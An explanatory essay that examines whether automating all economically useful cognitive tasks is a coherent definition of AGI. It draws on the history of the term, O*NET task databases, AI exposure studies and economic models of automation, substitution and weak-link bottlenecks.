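# Is the automation of all economically useful cognitive tasks a coherent target for AI development?

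## What is being asked when people ask whether AGI is a coherent target?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a hypothetical AI that would match or exceed people at the great majority of intellectual tasks. Several AI companies say they intend to build it, and the best-known definition, from OpenAI, is based on the valuable work it could do. But researchers and companies use the term for different things, and they disagree about whether it names a single level of ability that a machine could reach and people could recognise.

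A hypothetical AI system drafts contracts, audits accounts, writes software and plans conferences better than professionals do, but it works only through a computer and has no body, so it cannot wash a dish or carry tiles up to a roof. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026), a review of how companies and researchers define the term, reports that Google describes AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". The system meets that description. Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed in 2005 that a machine of human-level intelligence should be able to do the jobs people do. His list of jobs, reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, includes dishwasher and roofer's helper, so the system fails his standard. We can't tell whether it meets OpenAI's definition without first deciding whether manual work counts and how much of the total it makes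 up.

### Where the term and the goal came from

The ambition is older than the name. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight", a forecast that opens Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*

The term "artificial general intelligence" appears in a paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud argued that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could each automate weapons production so completely that rival powers would feel pressed to strike first. He needed a term for software that could run a war economy without people. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge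 and reason with it, and that are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where someone would otherwise have to think. His examples included organising a mine, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle. He did not require the systems to be conscious or to resemble the brain, and he expected them to evolve through "varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence".

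The research field's name has a different origin. Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but found nothing better. Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence*, an overview of the field, traces the idea to the "g factor" in psychology, a supposed common ability that would explain why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

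Accounts differ on what the new name was for. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that its users were frustrated that the field had narrowed to single tasks, such as chess for IBM's Deep Blue, and wanted to return to the original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, took it as a pejorative that divided colleagues into those doing meaningful work and everyone else. On either account, the name marked a contrast with single-task programs but left open how broad a system's abilities must be to count as AGI.

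Nilsson's 2005 paper, "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!", proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". A program passes if it can do the jobs that humans ordinarily do, and researchers can track progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines do acceptably. The Foresight Institute post reproduces a sample of 22 job titles, at least eight of which are mostly manual, including farm worker, hand packer and small engine repairer. Nilsson expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs. He replied that humans do all of them, and asked what else "human-level" could mean.

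Eight years later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, took up the proposal in *What is AGI?* (2013). The post lists four tests, from easier to harder: holding a half-hour conversation, making coffee in an unfamiliar house, earning a university degree and passing the employment test. It also suggests one way to run the employment test, which is to choose a list of economically important jobs, write a vocational exam for each and score the machine on all of them. The post concedes that this is a little unfair, since probably no single human could pass the exams for any long list of jobs.

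In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), twelve AGI researchers held that human intelligence is too varied for a comprehensive, fine-grained measure and settled for Nilsson's goal as a pragmatic target. In the passage they took from him, Nilsson claimed that real human-level AI would imply that machines could do "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay". He wanted researchers to get there by building general-purpose machines that people could teach as they teach an employee, rather than special-purpose systems. But a company could pass the employment test by writing a separate program for each of several thousand occupations. Nilsson also went beyond "most" in *The Future of Work*, where he described the goal of "strong AI" as automating all the tasks humans can perform, "cognitive as well as physical".

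OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition keeps Nilsson's focus on work but raises the standard from doing a job acceptably to doing it better than people. OpenAI also promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping, typically once that project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Keeping this promise requires some agreement on what counts as success.

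OpenAI's wording has varied. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work. When the company's chief executive restated its commitments in April 2026, he kept the mission of making AGI benefit humanity but did not define the term (Altman, 2026, *Our principles*).

### How physical work dropped out

Gubrud and Nilsson both described machines that did physical work, such as running mines and washing dishes. Mitchell traces the later omission of such work to Moravec's paradox, the 1988 observation that what people find easy tends to be hard for machines, and the reverse. Computers did difficult mathematics while robots struggled with doorknobs and laundry. Once it became obvious that this would continue, she told Scientific American, common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks. AGI came to mean mastery of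 cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person could do sitting at a computer with an internet connection.

Recent definitions explicitly limit AGI to non-physical work. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of AGI levels in 2023 that covers only non-physical tasks. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, uses the term for AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even on complicated projects that last months. It lists general-purpose robots among the things AGI might lead to, whereas Nilsson had counted them as part of the goal.

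Restricting the goal to non-physical tasks is practical because it lets people assess software without waiting for robotics. But the restricted goal is easier, and meeting it would not amount to meeting Nilsson's. The Charter definition does not explicitly make this restriction, since "economically valuable work" ordinarily includes physical work such as roofing. The full-automation target, which is to automate every cognitive task that has economic value, combines DeepMind's restriction to non-physical tasks with the "all" of Nilsson's later article.

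### Tasks, humans and generality

Definitions of AGI draw on the ideas of performing tasks, matching humans and generality, and a few rest almost entirely on one of these. Nilsson's test is based on tasks. It counts the jobs a machine can do "acceptably", a standard that an employer could set without comparing the machine with anyone. The Turing test is based on matching humans. In the version MIRI describes, a program wins if it fools half the judges in a 30-minute freeform conversation, whether or not it could do any job. A 2007 definition by Legg and Marcus Hutter is based on generality. As Fletcher and Khan report it, intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, with no reference to jobs or people.

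Real machines can have one of these properties without the others. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, says in Musser's September 2026 article *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general although barely articulate. Task performance is also distinct from generality. MIRI's post imagines a "Kludge AI" made by bolting together many of the best narrow programs. Such a machine might be superhuman at a few tasks but unable to apply what it had learned in one field to another.

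Most definitions nonetheless mix the three. Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI" and defines it by an "Economic Turing Test". As Fletcher and Khan describe the test, an AI agent passes for a given job if an employer hires it without learning that it is an AI, and AI counts as transformative once agents pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money. The table lists this definition with four others.

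| Definition | Tasks | Comparison with humans | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | Industrial and military operations | Rivals or surpasses the brain in complexity and speed | Essentially any phase; general knowledge |
| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | Economically valuable work | Outperforms humans | Most of that work |
| Google DeepMind levels, 2023 | Non-physical tasks | A scale from unskilled people up to all skilled people | A wide range, including learning new skills |
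| METR | Non-physical work, including months-long projects | Expert level | The vast majority |
| Mann's Economic Turing Test | Paid jobs | An employer cannot tell the difference | Half of jobs, weighted by money |

A definition that combines several criteria needs a single yes-or-no answer, even though a system may meet some of the criteria and not others. The Charter definition also requires a system to be "highly autonomous", and the desk system in the opening example would fail that condition if a person had to approve each of its steps. People can shift from one criterion to another without noticing. In Musser's account, many people have lately come to conflate generality with superhuman ability, and AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

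### What a system could do and what firms use it for

Nilsson first wrote that programs must perform the jobs humans perform. Later in the same paper, as MIRI notes, he required only that we be able to automate those jobs, even if no one has done so. One of his reasons was that many current jobs will probably disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did.

That change separates capability, what a system could do under stated conditions, from deployment, what firms use it for. Some definitions measure the economic effects of deployment. METR mentions two, one set at $100 billion in profits and another at 10% growth in world output. Neither reliably shows what a system can do. A system able to do every desk job might stand idle because it is too expensive or because the law requires a licensed human, while a narrow product that everyone wants might earn enormous profits. METR similarly says that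 whether AGI would depress wages or cause mass unemployment depends on adoption rates and regulatory barriers as well as on how fast capabilities advance.

Employment and revenue figures are only indirect evidence of whether a system meets a definition like the Charter's. But judging a system by its capabilities means relying on tests, which can mislead. Mitchell warns in the Scientific American article that a machine that scores well on the bar exam may not be able to do what a person with the same score can do.

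### Five meanings of "coherent"

A person who calls AGI an incoherent target may have any of several faults in mind.

- A target is consistent if no part of its description contradicts another. "A machine that does every job that only a human can do" is not.
- It is determinate if the description sorts possible systems into those that meet it and those that do not, with few cases left over. Philosophers of vagueness disagree about how much a blurred edge matters.
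- It has unity if it picks out one level of ability, so that a system which reaches part of it will reach the rest at about the same time. Without unity it is a bundle of achievements that may arrive years apart.
- It is attainable if some system that people could actually build would meet it.
- It is testable if people could find out, at a bearable cost, whether a given system had met it.

Well-known complaints about AGI concern different items on this list. The psychologist Alison Gopnik was attacking unity when she told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". She argued that different problems call for different abilities, and that these abilities can conflict. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but plan badly. If machines face the same trade-offs, a single system that excels at everything may be unattainable. Sam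 Altman was talking about determinacy when he said in a 2024 interview that he and his interviewer would probably not agree on the month or even the year in which AGI arrived. According to the Scientific American article, DeepMind's paper does not specify which tasks to use, how many of them make a system general, or how to set the human benchmark. Those gaps leave the paper's levels indeterminate and hard to test. Meredith Ringel Morris, its lead author, agrees that choosing the tasks is still "an active area of research".

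A target can do well on some of these criteria and badly on others. The threshold of $100 billion in profits is consistent, about as determinate as accounting allows, attainable for a large enough company and open to audit, but it has no unity as a level of ability because profit is not an ability. The full-automation target has a sharp boundary because it covers "all" useful cognitive tasks, so a single one that the machine cannot do shows that the target has not been met. However, it is harder to attain than the Charter definition, which requires only "most", and nobody can test a machine on every task. The Charter definition allows some failures, but applying it requires someone to decide what counts as one task and how much weight each task should have.

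## Which tasks count as economically useful, and how are they counted?

Economists who study automation routinely decide which tasks to count and how to count them. They divide jobs into tasks because a new technology usually takes over only parts of a job. Most of them start from O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that covers 923 occupations in detail. Its *Task Statements* file contains 18,796 short descriptions of work. Cardiologists, for example, "calculate valve areas from blood flow velocity measurements" and "answer questions that patients have about their health and well-being". Each counts as one task, even though the calculation has a right answer and the patients' questions could cover much of medicine.

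The list also depends on rules about which tasks to keep. Release 29.0 raised the minimum relevance rating for keeping a task from 10% to 25%, according to the database's change log, O\*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*. Excluding the 80 occupations whose ratings were already due for an update, the new rule affected 466 task statements in 228 occupations, although the work itself had not changed. By contrast, the work had changed when a later release added tasks involving drones to 55 occupations.

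### How finely to describe the work

O\*NET describes the same economy at several levels of detail. Its *GWAs to IWAs* lists 332 intermediate work activities, such as studying the details of artistic productions. Its *DWA Reference* divides these into 2,087 detailed activities, and the task statements are finer still. *Generative AI and Jobs*, a study by Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) for the International Labour Organization, used Poland's national classification, which has 29,753 tasks, about ten times as many as the international standard. Poland's count is presumably higher because its classification divides work more finely.

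How finely an analyst divides work into tasks affects whether a machine passes. If a machine can do the first four of the five steps in a piece of work but always fails at the last, an analyst who lists the work as one task will record a failure, while one who lists each step as a separate task will record 80% success.

Coarse task descriptions can also hide the difference between desk work and work done in person. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) points out that the activity "execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier cashing customers' cheques and an online merchant emailing confirmations. Software alone could do the merchant's version.

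### What exposure studies measure

*GPTs are GPTs* is the starting point for much later work on how many jobs AI could affect. In it, human raters and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, judged whether access to a large language model would cut the time a person needs for a task by at least half without lowering quality. They labeled a task directly exposed if a chatbot alone would do this, and used a separate label if someone would first have to build more software on top of the model. About 15% of US tasks were directly exposed, or between 47% and 56% when tasks that needed more software were included. The human raters and GPT-4 agreed on a task's label only about two-thirds of the time.

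Exposure is weaker than automation. A tool that halved the time for every task would make every task in the economy exposed, but people would still work half their present hours to produce the same output. Eloundou and colleagues found in their trial labelling that the threshold corresponded closely to whether the software could do the core of a task or nearly all of it. But someone who wants to know whether a machine can replace the worker needs a stricter test.

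The 2023 labels describe what people expected of early language models. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) repeated the exercise with seven newer models as raters and asked them to judge an AI agent that can browse the web and use office software. A task scores 1 if the agent alone would halve the time it takes. It scores an intermediate value, δ, if that saving would depend on extra software, deeper integration with a firm's systems or the ability to interpret images, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by the share of working time each task takes. The table gives the number of US workers in occupations that score above 0.5. The 2026 column uses the version of the index not adjusted to match data on actual AI use.

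| Credit for exposure that needs more than the basic system (δ) | 2023 labels | 2026 labels |
|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| Half (0.5) | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| Full (1) | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

In their main measure, Eloundou and colleagues gave half credit to tasks that a model could speed up only with additional software built around it. Mouchel and colleagues argue that data can't settle the right weight, because it is a judgement about how much unrealised potential should count today. The Charter definition leaves the same question open, since "systems that outperform humans" could mean a model as its developer sells it, or the model together with everything engineers could build around it in a year.

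### Counting by type, by hours and by pay

Suppose that an economy contains a hundred types of task, which fall into three groups.

| Group | Task types | Share of hours | Share of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 70 | 45% | 30% |
| Expert | 25 | 40% | 50% |
| Coordination | 5 | 15% | 20% |

Whether a system does "most" of the work depends on whether work is counted by task type, hours or pay. A system that does only the routine tasks covers 70% of task types, but 45% of hours and 30% of pay. One that does only the expert and coordination tasks covers 30% of task types, 55% of hours and 70% of pay, so it does most of the work by hours and pay but not by task type. A system that does only the expert tasks covers exactly half of pay, so one more task would give it a majority by that measure.

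Counting task types seems the worst of these methods, because rewriting the list can change the result. If a statistician merges the 70 routine types into 10 broader ones, the routine system does 10 types out of 40, or 25%, even though the system and the economy haven't changed. Its share measured by hours or pay stays the same, because the merged tasks keep their hours and wages.

Hours and pay are hard to measure for individual tasks. Employers pay for jobs rather than tasks, so someone has to divide each wage among the worker's tasks. Researchers have mostly approximated time or importance instead. Eloundou and colleagues gave double weight to the tasks that O\*NET classes as core, meaning those rated as important and considered relevant by most workers. They concede that ignoring a task's importance within a job gives odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers. Mouchel and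 colleagues used time shares estimated from surveys of how often workers do each task. They report that another team asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to estimate the times.

In the invented economy, the machine does most types of task, but they are the badly paid ones. Estimates suggest that language models are instead more exposed to well-paid work. Using the 2023 labels, Mouchel and colleagues put average exposure at 0.498 for the best-paid fifth of US workers and 0.177 for the worst-paid fifth. Language models would therefore probably come closer to doing "most" work if tasks were weighted by pay rather than by hours. This matters for the Economic Turing Test that Fletcher and Khan describe, which weights jobs by money. Any weighting by pay also has to specify a date, since the price of a task may fall once machines do it cheaply.

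### Where cognitive work ends

Limiting the target to cognitive tasks shortens the list, but only if people can agree on which tasks are cognitive. One simple rule is to count whatever a person can do on a computer. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) used an AI model, GPT-4o, to select occupations that mainly involve computer use and tasks that a worker can complete on a computer. This left 10,131 tasks in 512 occupations, a little over half of O\*NET's tasks. The paper reports that the model sometimes excluded nurses and teachers, whose work other researchers widely regard as exposed to AI.

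Nursing and teaching combine physical and cognitive work, often within a single task. Acute care nurses "set up, operate, or monitor invasive equipment", such as ventilators. A ventilator has to be connected by hand, but someone in another room could use their judgement to interpret its readings. Gubrud's 1997 wording would include that interpretation, because it covered any operation for which a person would otherwise have to think. The computer rule could exclude the whole task. Gubrud's wording makes the target much larger, because it also includes a surgeon's decisions and a roofer's estimate of how many tiles to order.

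Some work requires a person to be present but does not require strength or dexterity. Comforting a frightened patient, for example, is mostly talk, and a definition that covers "non-physical" tasks does not settle whether a voice from a loudspeaker would be enough. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) argues that task descriptions alone are often too vague to classify. It recommends adding survey data on the workplace, such as how much face-to-face contact a job involves and whether the worker is responsible for other people's safety.

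Mouchel and colleagues added such data and also told their raters to split each task into two to five parts and label it by the part that takes up most of its time. In the version of their index adjusted to match Claude use, general paediatricians fell from 0.48 on the 2023 labels to 0.05, and court reporters, who work in real time, fell from 0.96 to 0.21. However, this version also rated as not exposed 304 of the 1,288 tasks in their data for which people were already using Claude. Most of these involved some drafting or record-keeping within work that was slow for other reasons. People can use AI for a task without halving the time it takes, so the ratings may still be right as measures of exposure. But if the procedure were used to list cognitive work, it would leave out a good deal of paperwork that hospitals and schools pay people to do.

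### Where economic usefulness ends

The easiest way to test whether work is economically useful is to ask whether someone pays for it, and in practice the exposure studies rely on this test. Eloundou and colleagues note that their employment and wage data mainly cover documented employees in the formal economy and largely miss the self-employed.

A woman who manages her father's appointments, medication and insurance claims does unpaid what a professional care manager does for a fee. Because some people pay for this work, it counts as economically useful, and a system that automates "all" useful tasks must be able to do it. But weighting tasks by wages or paid hours leaves out the unpaid hours, so the work counts far less toward automating "most" useful tasks than the time people spend on it would suggest.

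Public goods cause a similar problem. When volunteers maintain free software, or a mathematician proves a theorem that others use for a century, most of the people who benefit don't pay for it. Wages then understate how useful the work is, sometimes by a great deal.

A strict payment test would also include harmful work. People earn money by writing scripts for telephone fraud, so the machine would have to write them too. Excluding harmful work means deciding what is harmful, and people disagree about that for many legal jobs, including the casino cashier's. Some systems are also trained to refuse harmful requests. A system that could write a fraud script but refuses would meet the requirement for that task if the definition is based on what it can do, but not if it is based on what it does on request.

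Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, makes the more basic objection that economic value is not a cognitive property, since a machine can match human thinking in areas where no labour market exists. This seems right, but how much it matters depends on why someone wants the definition. Whether people are paid for a task is a sensible test for predicting employment, but as a measure of ability it leaves out some difficult tasks that people do for free and gives weight to easy tasks that happen to pay well.

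### Whether the tasks add up to the job

Gmyrek and colleagues, following the economist David Autor, describe a job as a "bundle of tasks", but a machine that can do each task in the bundle may still be unable to do the job. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that task lists may systematically omit skills that competent workers use but nobody has written down. An experienced office manager may know, for instance, which supplier ignores emails and needs a phone call. Eloundou and colleagues also note that some tasks depend on earlier ones, and say that their analysis would be largely invalid if the task-based picture misrepresents how most work gets done.

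Dependence between tasks matters because errors accumulate. Suppose a job is a chain of 20 tasks, a machine does each one acceptably 98% of the time, and a single mistake spoils the result. If mistakes are independent, the machine completes the whole job successfully about 67% of the time (0.98^20). It would look reliable when tested on each task separately, even though about a third of its jobs would fail. The actual success rate could be higher if the system can detect and correct its own mistakes, or lower if an early misunderstanding affects every later task.

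Responsibility is harder to treat as a task. In many countries only a licensed person may sign an audit opinion or a prescription. If signing counts as a task, no machine, however capable, can meet the full-automation target until legislatures change the law. It seems better to count the work leading up to the signature and treat the licence as a question of deployment. But clients partly pay for someone to answer for the result, and a machine that prepares a perfect audit doesn't provide that. Such rules and norms also caused disagreement in *GPTs are GPTs*, where human raters and GPT-4 tended to have trouble rating tasks that call for human oversight, judgement or empathy.

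Nilsson's employment test avoids some of these problems because it covers the whole job, including anything the written list omits. Task-based definitions are easier to apply but need extra conditions. Aguilera Briones notes that the Charter definition doesn't specify which occupations count, what quality of work is required, or how much supervision, cost and time are allowed. Unless the definition limits supervision, a system could qualify even if it needed a person to carry work from each task to the next.

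### "All" compared with "most"

The choice of weights doesn't matter if the machine must do every task. Give each task a weight, *w*, with the weights adding up to 1, and let *x* be 1 if the machine can do the task and 0 if it cannot. The machine's share of work is the sum of *w* × *x* over all tasks. Doing "most" of the work requires a share above one half, and the invented economy shows how much that depends on the weights. If the target is "all" of the work, every *x* must be 1, so the share is 1 whatever the weights are. People who disagree about whether to count hours or pay can therefore still agree on whether a machine has met the full-automation target.

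In exchange, the list of tasks matters much more, because a task that only a few hundred people in the world do for a living can block success. O\*NET's change to its relevance rule would have little effect on a measure of "most" weighted by hours, because it concerned tasks peripheral to each occupation. Under "all", any one of those 466 statements could decide the outcome. A definition such as the one Fletcher and Khan attribute to Microsoft, in which AI matches human performance "at all tasks", is therefore no more exact than the list of tasks it relies on.

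Aguilera Briones describes an intermediate threshold, common in forecasting and work on risk, under which AI must be able to automate more than 90% of the economic roles that existed in 2025, whether or not firms adopt it. A single unusual task can't block this target, and the 2025 date fixes the list of roles. The result still depends on how tasks are weighted, although the weighting matters less as the threshold approaches 100%. In the invented economy, a system that did all the routine and expert tasks would cover 95% of task types, 85% of hours and 80% of pay, so it would pass a 90% threshold only if tasks were counted by type.

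### Do the useful tasks come as a package?

The blog post *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* offers a defence that would make most of these disputes unimportant. It replies to Shannon Vallor, a University of Edinburgh philosopher who compares general intelligence to phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning materials released. The post largely accepts that general intelligence is not a useful scientific concept but argues that AGI makes sense as a product, as a word processor does. "Processing words" is not a single ability either, and people still write for a living, yet everyone knows what a word processor is and how much it changed office work. The post argues that many intellectual tasks seem to "come bundled together", so one technology could cover enough of them to make human intelligence uneconomic without covering all of them.

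Exposure studies give this mixed support. Eloundou and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, wrote that it would be rare to find any occupation in which AI tools could do nearly all the work. The newer index gives stronger support for a bundle, at least for work with documents. When the index is adjusted to match Claude use, the score for paralegals rises from 0.53 to 0.86 and the score for market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89, while the scores for paediatricians and court reporters fall. If there is a bundle, it consists of desk work and leaves out much of what people do in person or in real time.

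The same index also offers a way to check the claim that the exact list matters little. When exposure that needs more than the basic system gets half credit, the 2023 and 2026 rankings of occupations are very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 would mean identical order. When that exposure gets no credit, the correlation drops to 0.54. On the 2023 labels, moving from no credit to full credit multiplies the number of exposed workers by more than 13. Reasonable people using different methods could roughly agree on which jobs AI affects most, but not on whether it had passed a threshold. All of this evidence is based on judgements about which tasks AI would speed up, so it can't show whether machines learn to do the tasks at about the same time, as the package claim requires.

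The comparison with word processors also has a weakness. Word processors changed what secretaries do, as the post says, but secretaries still have jobs. The example shows that a loosely defined product can transform work by doing part of it, which is a smaller change than making human intelligence uneconomic.

Bundling would help the Charter definition more than the full-automation target. If routine and expert tasks in the invented economy were automated together, a system would do most of the work whether measured by count, hours or pay, so nobody would need to choose among the three measures. But the five coordination tasks might take another decade to automate, and the full-automation target could not be met until then.

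## Does the set of useful tasks change when machines take it over?

In the invented economy, coordination tasks account for 20% of pay. That share would change if machines took over all the routine and expert work, because the automated work would become cheap and people would spend more of their money on coordination and new kinds of work. In *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, Togelius (2024) uses this shift to object to the Charter definition. He argues that if a technology outperforms people at most economically valuable work, that work will become less valuable, and people will mostly stop doing it and find something else. He calls it "preposterous" to claim that any technology would be better than us at work we came up with specifically in response to it.

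Farming is his main historical case. A person living a thousand years ago could hardly have imagined an economy in which few people farm and many are management consultants, rheumatologists or software developers. More than half of England's people once worked in agriculture, and machines now do most of what they did. Farm machinery outperforms humans at most of the work that was valuable then, but nobody considers it AGI, and it does only a small part of the work people pay for today.

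Cognitive work has changed in the same way. Offices used to employ clerks to do sums that a spreadsheet now does for almost nothing. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a preliminary study of US growth by two Stanford economists, reports that a computer chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet computers' share of private-business income, which rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, has since fallen to 3.0%.

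Togelius also considers the reverse case, in which someone takes a large language model to the distant past with a computer and a big battery. The model could not milk a cow or harvest wheat, and an economy of farmers could support only a few advisers. Whether a machine does "most" of the valuable work therefore depends on the century as well as on the machine. Togelius is right that a definition without a date is relative to a particular time and culture. He concludes that AGI is a useless concept, but that doesn't follow, because a definition can include a date.

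### Three lists of tasks

"Economically valuable work" could refer to any of three lists.

- The fixed basket contains the useful tasks, with their weights, as they stood at a stated date.
- The current basket contains the useful tasks, with their weights, after the economy has adjusted to the machines.
- The open list contains every task that could ever have value, including work nobody has thought of yet.

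Whether machines do most of the work can depend on whether it is measured against the fixed or the current basket. Suppose that each unit of output needs ten different tasks and that each task takes a person one hour. An economy with 100 hours of labour can then make 10 units. Machines then take over nine of the tasks at almost no cost, people spend all 100 hours on the tenth, and output rises to 100 units. The machines do 90% of the work measured against the fixed basket, from before they arrived, but almost none of it measured by value against the current basket. This is because competition has pushed the price of their nine tasks close to zero, so nearly all spending goes to the tenth.

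The second figure, the machines' share of current spending, depends on competition, so it partly measures market power. If one company owned every machine and charged slightly less than the work would cost by hand, that share would stay close to 90%, even though the machines could do exactly the same things.

The example also assumes that tasks cannot replace one another, so extra bookkeeping never makes up for missing legal advice. Economists describe how easily buyers can switch between tasks by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 in the example. The table shows how the machines' share of the current basket would change, under competition, as their nine tasks became almost free.

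| Elasticity (σ) | How tasks relate | Machines' share of current spending |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Plenty of one task does little to relieve a shortage of another | Falls towards 0% |
| Exactly 1 | People spend a constant share of their money on each task | Stays at 90% |
| Above 1 | Cheap tasks can largely take the place of expensive ones | Rises towards 100% |

If clients would accept more automated research in place of a meeting with an adviser, for example, automating research would take business away from advisers. Among existing tasks, value therefore shifts away from the automated ones only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1. Jones and Tonetti think it is, and set it at 0.3. Most estimates of how easily firms can substitute capital for labour are below 1, and Jones and Tonetti argue that σ must be lower still. The falling income share of computers also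 suggests that σ is below 1.

The same study roughly estimates what has happened to a real fixed basket. Jones and Tonetti had an OpenAI research tool list essential tasks that existed in 1950 and still exist, then judge when machines took over each one. In US private business, the automated share of these tasks rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975 and 81% in 2023. Capital's share of income rose much less, from 35% to 42%, so people still earned most of the income. They call the measurement "heroic", and some of their results weaken a great deal if automation was only half as fast. But if the figures are even roughly right, machines were doing most of the task types in the 1950 basket by 1975.

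Machines can therefore automate a fixed basket of tasks, and doing so can make people much richer, as output rises tenfold in the example. But the history shows that many separate machines, built over decades, can meet the "most" version of the target without anyone noticing that a threshold has been crossed.

### The tasks that are left

Economists call the tenth task in the example a weak link, meaning the slowest or most fragile part of a complicated process, which limits the whole. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains the idea through Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

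Jones and Tonetti calculate how much weak links would limit output if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share *s* of GDP, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)). Software is about 2% of US GDP, so with σ at 0.3, free, unlimited software would raise output by less than 1%. They assume cognitive labour is about a third of GDP, and automating all of it would raise output by about 18%. A similar calculation in an essay by Jones gives 19%, according to Conversable Economist.

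Those figures describe an economy that has fully met the automation target, with machines doing every cognitive task at no cost. Output rises by less than a fifth because people still have to lay bricks and lift patients. But the result is very sensitive to σ. Output more than triples at 0.75 and becomes infinite at 1. The calculation also leaves out any effect of free cognitive work on research, including research into robots. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI executives to how seriously economists take these bottlenecks.

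Weak links also change prices. The economist William Baumol noticed in the 1960s that a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time to perform as it did in Beethoven's day. But musicians' wages have to keep up with wages in industries that have become more productive, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Because of this effect, known as Baumol's cost disease, the work machines can't do tends to take up a growing share of the current basket. Jones and Tonetti imagine an economy in which machines become infinitely productive at 95% of tasks but can never do the other 5%, such as calming a patient with dementia through a confused night or negotiating a delicate business deal. With σ at 0.3, their formula implies that output rises by a factor of about 3.6. After that, the economy can grow only as fast as people get better at the remaining tasks.

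How soon the last few tasks matter is less clear. Jones and Tonetti simulated economies in which machines eventually do everything and others in which 3% of tasks always need people. When machines improved at the pace of US private business since 1950, the two kinds of economy looked the same for 75 years. When all machines improved as fast as computers have, growth exploded before 2060 unless some essential tasks still needed people. The last few tasks could therefore be decisive within a few decades or make no visible difference in the lifetime of most people now alive.

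### Where new work comes from

The argument so far has kept the list of tasks fixed and changed only their prices. Togelius also expects people to invent new work. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's well-known paper *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018) models this process with tasks ordered from simple to complex. Automation lets machines do increasingly complex existing tasks, while innovation adds new tasks that are more complex still. The balance between the two determines how labour fares. The model assumes that people start with an advantage in the new tasks, which is the point in dispute when the machine is a hypothetical AGI.

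There is good evidence that new work has appeared on a large scale. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, linked eight decades of new job titles to US census records and found that most current employment is in job specialties introduced since 1940. Apollo's *60% of today's workers are employed in occupations that didn't exist* (2024) charts this finding. But a new job title does not always require a new ability. A social media manager, for example, writes copy and answers complaints, which people already did for newspapers and department stores. A machine that could do the older jobs might need little extra training for the newer one.

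The pace of new work isn't guaranteed either. Autor and colleagues found that innovations that help workers raised demand for labour in an occupation, while innovations that automate what workers do lowered it. Over the last four decades, the harm from automation grew stronger, but the benefit from helpful innovations did not.

Jones and Tonetti describe the same history without any new tasks. In their model, a task is something people have always needed to do, such as tilling the soil, and only the procedure changes, from hand tools to an ox and plough to a satellite-guided tractor. They chose this partly for simplicity. Whether the list of tasks changes depends on how finely someone describes the work. "Curing the sick" has been on the list for thousands of years, while "reading an MRI scan" is recent. A list of broad tasks hardly changes, but it is hard to test a machine on tasks that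 broad.

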